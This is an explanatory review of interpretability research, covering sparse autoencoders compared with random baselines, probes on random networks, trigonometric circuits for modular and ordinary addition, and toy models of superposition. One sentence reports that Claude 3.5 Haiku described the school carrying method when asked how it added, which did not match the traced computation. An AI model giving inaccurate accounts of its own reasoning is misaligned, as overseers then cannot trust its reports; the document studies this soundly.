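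| SAE type | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies | Explained variance, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% | 0.71 |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% | 0.71 |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% | 0.71 |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% | 0.71 |

With equal frequencies, the three unsuccessful types still explained about 67% of the variance, which researchers would normally consider reasonably good. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit makes training less likely to settle on alternative directions.

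When features occurred with unequal frequencies, the SAEs recovered mainly the most common ones. They missed many features but still reconstructed the data fairly well, partly because the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most frequent 43% for nearly 99%. The features that TopK missed therefore make up very little of the data, though they could matter a great deal to someone looking for a rare behaviour.

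The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike topics and vocabulary in real text. The team repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again recovered features best. With 20 active directions, TopK's average similarity to the true features was 0.64, against 0.31 to 0.44 for the other types. It also explained the most variance, 0.90 against 0.77 to 0.84. Explained variance can therefore help rank SAEs, but a good score does not establish that an SAE has found the true features.

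### SAEs with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different test for SAEs trained on real models. An SAE has an encoder, which determines which directions are active, and a decoder, which contains the directions. They trained SAEs with either the encoder or the decoder left random, and compared them with fully trained ones. If the usual scores measure how well an SAE has learned features, the fully trained SAEs should score much higher.

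They used three baselines. The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training. The frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine which inputs activate each direction. The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The team added this version after noticing that ordinary SAEs improve quickly while their directions barely move. In one run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with a final value of 0.86, while most directions were still close to their starting points.

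The models were Gemma-2-2B from Google and Llama-3-8B from Meta. Probing here means predicting a concept, such as sentiment or a person's profession, from the single most informative SAE direction, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing test changes one fact while leaving others alone. For example, an edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but still treat its inhabitants as French speakers. The score is the average of success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others. These are the results for BatchTopK, with about 160 directions active at a time:

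| Model and measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 12: explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Gemma, layer 12: probing | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Gemma, layer 12: editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |
| Gemma, layer 19: explained variance | 0.887 | 0.812 | 0.555 | 0.562 |
| Gemma, layer 19: probing | 0.806 | 0.758 | 0.730 | 0.722 |
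| Gemma, layer 19: editing | 0.512 | 0.509 | 0.493 | 0.492 |
| Llama, layer 16: explained variance | 0.805 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 0.424 |
| Llama, layer 16: probing | 0.766 | 0.752 | 0.689 | 0.713 |
| Llama, layer 16: editing | 0.533 | 0.519 | 0.491 | 0.492 |

The team also measured how easy the directions were to interpret. One language model described each direction based on the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which new texts would activate the direction. On Gemma, the predictions were 90% accurate for fully trained BatchTopK SAEs and 88% accurate for the soft-frozen version. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of directions scored above 70%.

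The evidence is mixed for Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. In their headline figures, the frozen-decoder baseline scores 0.69 on probing, against 0.72 for the trained SAE, and the soft-frozen baseline scores 0.73 on editing, against 0.72. On the layer these figures come from, neither baseline matched the trained SAE on both tests. Across both models and two SAE types, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three training runs per version, the comparisons could have missed some real differences.

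Ten of the 19 probing and editing comparisons without a significant difference involve the soft-frozen decoder, which is much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in Gemma typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a good deal, even though its directions cannot line up fully with the features. Raising the required similarity to 0.95 lowered the probing score only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, which is still well above the frozen decoder's editing score.

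The editing test also had little power to separate the versions on two of the three layers. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve all the other facts but fail to change the target fact. Fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on Gemma's layer 19 and on Llama. One random baseline on Llama had an explained variance of zero and still scored 0.485.

Frozen versions of TopK were competitive on Gemma too. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK's success on artificial data came from the simplified setting. But the comparison does not measure how many of Gemma's true features an SAE recovers, so TopK could still recover more of them than the other types do. If an SAE with random parts scores nearly as well as a trained one, the trained SAE's score is weak evidence that it learned features, though it may still have found some.

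### Probing a network that has learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies ordinary analysis methods to BERT with random weights. The experiment averaged the network's activations over each of 300 sentences from film reviews, then tested for correlations between sentiment and the main directions of variation in every layer. Several correlations were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and a simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

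By design, the analysis does not correct for the number of tests. In 200 independent tests on data with no real pattern, about ten will pass a 5% threshold by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here lowering it to 0.025%. According to the paper, the correlations in random BERT would probably not survive such a correction.

The probe's success is harder to dismiss as luck because film reviews contain words such as "awful" and "excellent". A random network still turns different words into different activations, and the probe can learn which activations go with positive reviews. The activations therefore contain information about sentiment, even though the network did not learn to compute it.

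The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with many random copies instead of with guessing. The researcher applies the same method to $B$ random networks, and calculates

$\hat{p} = \dfrac{1 + k}{B + 1}$

where $k$ is the number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one. A small value means that random networks rarely do so well. The paper reports this test for three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks.

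Sentiment probes on every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on the random networks. Their advantage over those probes grew in later layers. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, were significantly better on trained BERT than on the random networks only in the middle layers.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. The random networks kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. These embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, which fell to about 38% after they passed through random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network.

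Testing many layers raises the problem of multiple comparisons again. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value of $\hat{p}$ is 1/101, or about 0.0099. A Bonferroni correction across BERT's 12 layers would require a value of about 0.0042 or less, so no layer could pass with fewer than 239 random networks, however large its advantage.

A probe that fails this test may still be reading real information. The sentiment experiment did not detect a contribution from training, but this does not show that BERT has no representation of sentiment. Averaging activations over a whole sentence may dilute information that BERT represents at only a few tokens.

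### SAEs on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar comparison for SAEs. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- a model with random weights of the same average size and spread as the trained ones
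- a model with the same kind of random weights but the trained embeddings
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random numbers for every token, so that even two occurrences of the same word looked different

A language model described a sample of directions from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge which pieces of text activated each direction. In many settings, random models scored close to trained ones. The control scored near chance, so the procedure does not produce convincing descriptions for everything. Random models scored relatively low at the smallest Pythia sizes, and the gap between random and trained models narrowed as the models grew. This fits earlier work in which the same kind of score clearly separated trained from random single-layer networks.

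A direction in a random network can be easy to describe. For example, one direction was active on the token "Stark", whether it came from Starkville, Tony Stark or the name of a lighting company. The language model described it as being about people or entities with authority, but the direction only detected the token.

Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each direction's activity was spread across different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a direction's total activation that falls on token $t$, the spread is the entropy

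$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$

The entropy of a direction's activity across tokens, measured here in bits, is 0 for a direction that responds to one token and 3 for one that responds equally to eight. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, while in random models it stayed low. Trained models also had some directions that responded to many tokens and still had accurate descriptions. In random models, the descriptions generally got worse as the activity spread over more tokens.

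Entropy is an imperfect measure of abstraction, because the control's directions also had high entropy but no clear meaning. High entropy is informative only when the direction also has an accurate description.

The paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later title emphasizes the scores, and Heap and colleagues state that they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. Korznikov and colleagues cite the result as evidence that SAEs find spurious features in networks with no learned structure. Calling the features spurious goes further than Heap and colleagues do, since a direction that reliably detects "Stark" corresponds to something real in the input.

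### What random layers preserve

The main objection to these tests is that a random network is not empty. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a simple calculation. Suppose that an input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a list of features, few of them active at once, and $D$ contains their directions. A random layer that multiplies the input by a matrix $W$ produces

$Wx = (WD)z$

The same features are active as before, and only their directions have changed. An SAE trained on the output could therefore find structure that was already in the text.

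Real layers also contain non-linear steps, so the team trained SAEs on the output of small random MLPs. Some inputs contained planted features and others were unstructured noise. On the inputs, SAEs needed far fewer active directions to reconstruct the structured data than the noise. On the outputs, the difference was much smaller, partly because the random MLP had made the noise look sparse. Random networks may therefore both preserve structure and add the appearance of it. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect matters more in random language models.

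In earlier work on chess, by contrast, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that words already correspond to rare, meaningful concepts, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. If so, a random network would preserve much of what people look for in text but less of what they look for in chess.

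The choice of random network therefore determines what the comparison can show. In the geography experiment, comparing against a completely random network would have made information already in the embeddings look like a contribution of the trained layers. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the later layers isolates what those layers add. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers or use a partly trained network.

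If a method scores higher on a trained network than on a suitable random one, training contributed something to the score. This comparison doesn't identify what the method detected, which could still be a confounder such as genre.

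## Arithmetic in small networks and in language models

Researchers who plant a mechanism in a network know what to look for, but planting can produce weights that ordinary training would not. Arithmetic avoids this problem because researchers know the right answer to every sum and can train a network to add without planting a method. They can then check whether language models, which learn to add from ordinary text, use a similar method.

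### A small transformer that adds on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Adding two numbers modulo $P$ means dividing their sum by $P$ and keeping the remainder. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to do this with $P = 113$.

They kept the network as simple as they could. It had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. They left out layer normalisation, a rescaling step in ordinary transformers that complicates the algebra. Each number was a single token rather than a string of digits. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. After training, they found that the scores for the possible answers came almost entirely from the MLP's neurons, so they could also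 ignore the path that bypasses the MLP.

The network uses trigonometry:

1. The embeddings turn each number $a$ into a point on each of several circles, $(\cos w_k a, \sin w_k a)$. Here $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the frequency $k$ is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go around that circle.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the points for $a$ and $b$ into a point for their sum. With $u = w_k a$ and $v = w_k b$ as the two angles, they use the identity $\cos(u+v) = \cos u \cos v - \sin u \sin v$ and the matching one for the sine.
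3. For each possible answer $c$, the output weights compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is 1 if $c$ is correct.
4. The network adds up these values across frequencies.

The score for each answer is therefore approximately

$s(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$

where $\alpha_k$ is the strength of each frequency.

A sum with a smaller modulus shows why the network needs more than one frequency. Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are about 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. With both strengths set to 1, the scores are:

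| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer leads its neighbours by only 0.38. Adding frequency 2, which puts different numbers next to each other, increases the lead to 1.60.

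The first clue to this mechanism was that the embeddings had substantial components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies. Later parts of the network used five of those six. Periodic weights could have been a by-product of something else, so Nanda and colleagues also checked the later steps. The output weights used ten directions in the MLP's activations, two for each frequency. Along each direction, the sine or cosine of $w_k(a+b)$ explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the activations. The formula for $s(c)$, with five fitted strengths, explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores.

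Ablation supported the same conclusion. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores clearly raised the network's loss (its average error), while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The loss was already tiny, so the improvement has no practical value, but it suggests that the other components only added noise. Deleting the ten directions from the MLP's activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

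A simple polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons, but it fit the others less well. Even so, the evidence is much stronger than what researchers have for most circuits in language models.

### Grokking

The team mainly wanted to explain grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to get new examples right long after it has learned its training examples. Their network soon got every training sum right but still failed on most unseen sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose quickly to nearly 100%.

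Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could look for them in earlier versions using two measures. Restricted loss is the network's error when its scores keep only the five key frequencies. Excluded loss is its error on the training sums when those five frequencies are removed from its scores. Removing them should damage answers that depend on the trigonometric circuit but not memorised ones.

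| Passes through the data | Phase | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorisation | Training loss and excluded loss fell, while restricted loss stayed high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while test loss stayed flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Cleanup | Test loss dropped suddenly and the weights shrank sharply |

The circuit had therefore been forming for thousands of passes before it visibly improved test accuracy. Accuracy jumped when training removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the circuit. Nanda and colleagues attribute this removal to weight decay, which constantly pulls weights towards zero during training. The circuit produces the right answers with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure.

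Barez and colleagues describe later work that developed this into a theory in which a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient general one. The theory correctly predicted two new effects. In ungrokking, a network that has grokked goes back to memorising when it is trained further on a much smaller dataset. In semi-grokking, the delayed improvement stops well short of perfect accuracy.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) argues that the algorithm is present even earlier. Some networks trained on sums with many wrong labels reached only 0.40% accuracy. The experimenters extracted the phases of the waves in these networks' weights (how far each wave is shifted) and used them to build idealised networks, which reached 95.8%. Because the experimenters supplied the clean waves themselves, the result shows that the original networks had learned suitable phases, but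 not that they contained a working algorithm.

Nanda and colleagues could calculate the two measures only because they had already worked out how the finished network works, and they could not predict when a network would grok. Their analysis also does not explain why training finds waves at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not discover waves just because a network can add with them, and looks for the cause in the statistics of the training data.

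### The Clock and the Pizza

A small change to a network's architecture can change the mechanism it learns. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the algorithm above the Clock. The Clock's second step multiplies a value that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Attention can do this because it multiplies what one position holds by a weight that can depend on another position. Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59, and in some networks fixed all the attention weights at a constant value. Those networks still learned the task, but used a different algorithm, which the team named the Pizza.

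The Pizza also starts by placing both numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. This point lies inside the circle, at

$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\Big)$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to, much like finding the right slice of a pizza. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ordinary neurons.

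The two algorithms give different scores at each frequency:

- Clock: $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$
- Pizza: $\left|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)\right|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$

The extra factor lowers the Pizza's score for the right answer when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. Both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2 modulo 7. At frequency 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1.00 for both sums, while the Pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3. At frequency 2, the Pizza's score for 6 + 3 is 0.90, so a second circle compensates for the low score on the first. In a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined closely, one circle alone gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

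The team isolated each circle in that network and compared its scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The Pizza formula's better fit showed that the Clock formula was wrong for this network. Someone who had tested only the Clock formula could have taken 75% as reasonable support for it, since circuits typically have faithfulness scores in the same range.

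Zhong and colleagues then varied the share of ordinary attention from zero to 100%. Networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp threshold, which was higher for wider networks. Some seemed to combine the two algorithms. Many fitted neither, because their embeddings did not form clean circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, met the team's strict test for circles. The team left most of the others unexplained.

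### The case for one shared account

Later researchers argue that these differences are smaller than they look. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare the networks to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. This works because 91 is 7 × 13. A prime such as 113 cannot be factored this way, so the theorem cannot split addition modulo 113 into smaller problems.

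The networks can do something similar with approximate groups. A neuron with a given frequency responds to numbers that are close together on its circle. In the example with modulus 7, the numbers closest to 2 are 1 and 3 at frequency 1, and 5 and 6 at frequency 2. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of three, and only 2 is in both groups.

McCracken and colleagues also proved that a few frequencies are enough. Suppose a network with modulus $n$ uses $m$ frequencies chosen at random, all with equal strength. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than $\delta m$, provided that

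$m > \dfrac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$

For $n = 113$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, four frequencies are enough, and a modulus ten times larger needs only six. The team trained multi-layer perceptrons and transformers with up to four layers and found that the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

The number of frequencies also depended on the network's design. Perceptrons with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings used every available frequency. Adding trainable embeddings or another layer reduced the number to a handful, for reasons McCracken and colleagues do not know.

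Under their account, the Clock and the Pizza can be different implementations of one general method. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the Clock does not arise in ordinary training. They grouped the neurons in the first MLP layer by frequency and looked at each group's inputs together. In a Clock network, the points for all pairs of numbers should form a ring. They found a filled disc, as expected of a Pizza network, even in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock. They found the same resemblance to the Pizza across hundreds of trained networks.

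The evidence for this stronger claim is mixed. One of Zhong and colleagues' measures compares how the scores respond to small changes in each of the two inputs. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated it, the groups with and without ordinary attention still differed strongly on average, though the measure could not classify every network. They also found that some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention respond directly to the sum, which suggests that attention does some of the multiplying. However, they trained the two groups with different learning rates and weight decay, so the remaining differences may not come from attention alone.

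He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain how single neurons combine to give the answer in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They used a simpler network that adds the two embeddings before the MLP. This makes it resemble the Pizza networks, so their results cannot determine whether the Clock exists. Each neuron settles on one frequency, and its output contains a signal that peaks at the right answer plus other terms that depend on the neuron's phase. When the phases are spread evenly around the circle, most of these other terms cancel, much as random errors cancel in a majority vote.

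Two false peaks remain, at twice each input. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, they are at 1 and 3, the remainders when 8 and 10 are divided by 7. The right answer, 2, still scores much higher. The formula from He and colleagues gives relative scores of 2.5 for 2, 0.75 for 1 and 3, and −1 for the rest.

They also explain where the frequencies come from. Each neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. The frequency that starts out strongest, with its input and output phases best aligned, grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron. Networks that differ only in their random starting weights can therefore use the same method with different frequencies.

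Similar periodic features appear in other kinds of networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a model that learned modular addition on images. It also grokked and combined periodic features using trigonometric identities. Periodic features are therefore the best-supported part of the shared account. Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is.

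### Ordinary addition in language models

Language models instead learn ordinary addition, which does not wrap around, from text in which people write numbers in base 10. Two studies of much the same models described them in very different terms.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to study four open models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3) on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copied information about the numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLPs in the middle and later layers produced the answer. In the smaller Llama model, this circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four basic operations. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these later layers were enough to get the answers right.

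Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One in the smaller Llama responds strongly to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158. Others respond when one of the inputs falls in a certain range. Each neuron raises the scores of the numbers that fit its rule, and their combined effect gives the right answer the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with both memorisation and a single general algorithm.

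They classified 91% of the most important neurons under at least one type of rule. A neuron counted as a match if the overlap between the prompts that activated it most and the prompts that the rule predicted met a threshold of 0.6, so the rule may not explain all of a matched neuron's activity. As a stronger test than matching activation patterns alone, they also switched off the neurons for each type of rule and compared the effect on sums that fit the rule with the effect on sums that do not.

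Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They also used GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1-8B, a later version of the smaller Llama. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models were right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time respectively. The researchers modelled the activations for a number $a$ as a mixture of

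$a,\quad \cos\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\big),\quad \sin\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\big)\qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$

The first term traces a straight line, and each pair of waves traces a circle. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. This representation has four circles that share one line.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it one sum, patched in activations for a number from another, and measured how much the score of the other sum's answer rose. Patching in the real activations raised it by 8.34 at the most effective layer, and patching in only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21. Nine directions chosen only to capture as much variation as possible raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no comparable effect, so the result is not due merely to the formula's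 flexibility.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds using a version of the Clock. Attention heads move the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the final position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs read the answer from it. The activations at the final position fit a helix for $a + b$ well, which the researchers take as strong evidence for the Clock. But a different calculation could also produce a helix for the sum. For example, in small networks, the Clock and the Pizza both produce waves in $a + b$ but compute them differently.

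The helix also doesn't fully explain how the models represent numbers. It did worse than the nine general directions on whole-number division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the models may use additional structure for these tasks.

Anthropic researchers reported a third account in 2025, of their own model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt, but found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the size of the answer, another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, which does not match what the researchers traced.

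### Comparing the accounts

The three descriptions are more compatible than their names suggest. For example, a neuron that responds to odd numbers both follows a simple rule and detects a wave with period 2. The circles with periods 2 and 5 together determine the last digit. In 36 + 59, one number is even and the other is odd, so the sum is odd. Their remainders on division by 5 are 1 and 4, so the sum is divisible by 5. Since it is also odd, it must end in 5. The straight line and the circle with period 100 could provide the sum's approximate size. Claude may do something like this, but the traced paths do not establish that it uses a helix.

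Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves to represent numbers, but consider them part of a more complicated mechanism. They disagree with Kantamneni and Tegmark about how a model gets from the two numbers to the answer. If the model relies mostly on one rotation, the rotation should apply to all pairs of numbers in much the same way, but if it relies on many separate rules, accuracy should fall wherever few of them apply. For their main patching experiments, both teams selected prompts that the models already answered correctly, so those experiments cannot show which account better explains the mistakes.

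| | Small networks, modular addition | Language models, ordinary addition |
|---|---|---|
| Waves | A few frequencies, which depend partly on the random starting weights | Periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, related to base 10 |
| Size of the number | No straight line needed, since the answer wraps around | A straight line alongside the circles |
| Combining the inputs | Clock, Pizza or a mixture, with the details disputed | A proposed rotation, or many simple rules |
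| Evidence for the whole mechanism | A formula that explains 95% of the variance in one network's scores | Partial accounts that researchers have not yet combined |

Periodic features carried over best from small networks to language models, even though ordinary addition does not require them. Work on the small networks may have influenced this result by leading researchers to look for such features. Kantamneni and Tegmark's comparisons against a polynomial and against shuffled numbers partly answer this concern, because either could have shown that the helix was unnecessary. The exact frequencies did not carry over, and nobody has reduced a language model's addition to one formula that works as well as the one for Nanda's network.

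### Why study small systems?

Nanda recommends a general strategy based on the work on grokking:

1. Simplify: find the smallest setting that still shows the puzzling behaviour.
2. Reverse-engineer: work out the resulting network in as much detail as possible.
3. Extrapolate: decide which lessons should hold elsewhere, and turn them into tests where possible.
4. Verify: run those tests on larger models, other tasks, different random seeds or earlier stages of training.

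The last two steps prevent researchers from treating one well-understood network as typical. Nanda expected broader lessons about how to investigate a network to carry over beyond modular addition, but not the trigonometry. The work on the helix suggests that he was too pessimistic about the trigonometry, at least for arithmetic. The Pizza networks show why it matters to verify a finding even on networks that differ only slightly from the original.

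Supporters of this approach often compare it to biology. Gregor Mendel worked out rules of heredity by crossing peas, because their traits were easy to separate and count. Judah Folkman, a cancer researcher, found drugs that cured tumours in mice, on which researchers could run experiments that would have been impossible on patients. When a reporter asked what the result meant, Folkman limited his claim to mice that had cancer. Supporters argue that a result about a small network can also be worth having before anyone knows whether it applies to a large one, as long as researchers are as careful as Folkman about what they claim.

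Work on small networks may miss mechanisms that appear only in large models, such as those that need ten layers or develop only after training on a vast range of text. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Nanda said that whether findings hold at scale was an empirical question, with little data so far. The main evidence at the time was that induction heads, first found in two-layer models, also appeared in every transformer that Nanda and others had checked. The largest of these had about 13 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3, a leading model from 2020.

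Small and large transformers both have attention heads and MLPs, but these parts can do different jobs in each. In the modular addition experiments, fixing the attention weights or adding trainable embeddings was enough to change what the small networks learned. A mechanism found in a small network may therefore be absent from a language model because of the model's size, its training text or a minor design choice, and researchers have to vary these separately to find out which one is responsible.

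## Superposition in toy models and in language models

A language model has to represent far more than the few waves a network needs for modular addition. Superposition would let it represent more features than it has dimensions, but with some interference between them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that a small network learns to do this when its features are rare enough. This result became one of the main arguments for studying language models through SAEs instead of individual neurons.

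### How the toy model works

The network receives a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. It compresses them into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers, then tries to recover the original:

$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature. Multiplying by $W^T$ measures how far $h$ points along each of those directions, $b$ adds a constant to each reading, and the ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the reconstruction loss

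$L = \mathbb{E}\sum_{i} I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$

where $I_i$ is the importance that the experimenter assigns to feature $i$. The data are artificial. Each feature is zero for a chosen share of the inputs, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random strength between 0 and 1.

Two features can share one dimension if they point in opposite directions. The network stores the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one. When only the first is active, at full strength, the reading is 1 for the first and −1 for the second, and the ReLU turns the −1 into 0. When both are active at full strength, they cancel and the network outputs 0 for both. If each is independently active 1% of the time, both are active in about one input in 10,000, so sharing causes very little error.

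Elhage and colleagues trained the network on five features of decreasing importance, with two dimensions to store them in. At zero sparsity, it represented the two most important features in a dimension each and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, nothing removes the interference between features, and the network represented only the most important ones at every sparsity level.

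### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon is small enough to work out by hand. Put the five directions 72° apart and give each a squared length of 1.447. The overlap between two directions is that squared length times the cosine of the angle between them, which comes to 0.447 for neighbours and −1.171 for the others. A bias of −0.447 cancels the overlap between neighbours. If only feature 1 is active, with a strength of 1, the network recovers it perfectly:

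| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1.447 | 0.447 | −1.171 | −1.171 | 0.447 |
| With the bias | 1.000 | 0 | −1.618 | −1.618 | 0 |
| After the ReLU | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network makes errors when two features are active at once. If features 1 and 2 are both at full strength, it outputs the right two features but gives each a strength of 1.45. If features 1 and 3 are both at full strength, it outputs neither, and instead gives a strength of 0.45 to feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive.

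How much this matters depends on how often features are on at the same time. The next table gives the average squared error for the pentagon and for a network that stores two features perfectly and uses the best constant guess for each of the other three. To keep the arithmetic simple, all five features are equally important and are either fully on or fully off.

| Chance that each feature is active | Two features stored separately | Pentagon |
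|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.51 |

Below about 25%, the pentagon wins. Above that, the network does better to give up on three features altogether.

This toy model does not always produce pentagons. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained larger versions and found the pentagon's angles when features were active 25% of the time. When features were active only 0.1% of the time, the arrangement had no clean geometry, although the overlaps stayed below some upper limit.

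### What the toy model assumes

In a toy model, the experimenter chooses the features and makes them vary independently. A network could merge "taxi" and "sports car" into "car" to save space, but independent features have nothing in common to merge, so the toy network can only overlap them or drop them.

Correlations between features also change their geometry. Olah and colleagues trained a version of the toy model with two sets of 100 features, in which features from different sets never occurred together. The overlaps between the sets varied much more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. Such overlaps cause no errors in practice because the features involved never occur together. Researchers who found a similar pattern in a language model therefore could not attribute it to a shortage of space alone.

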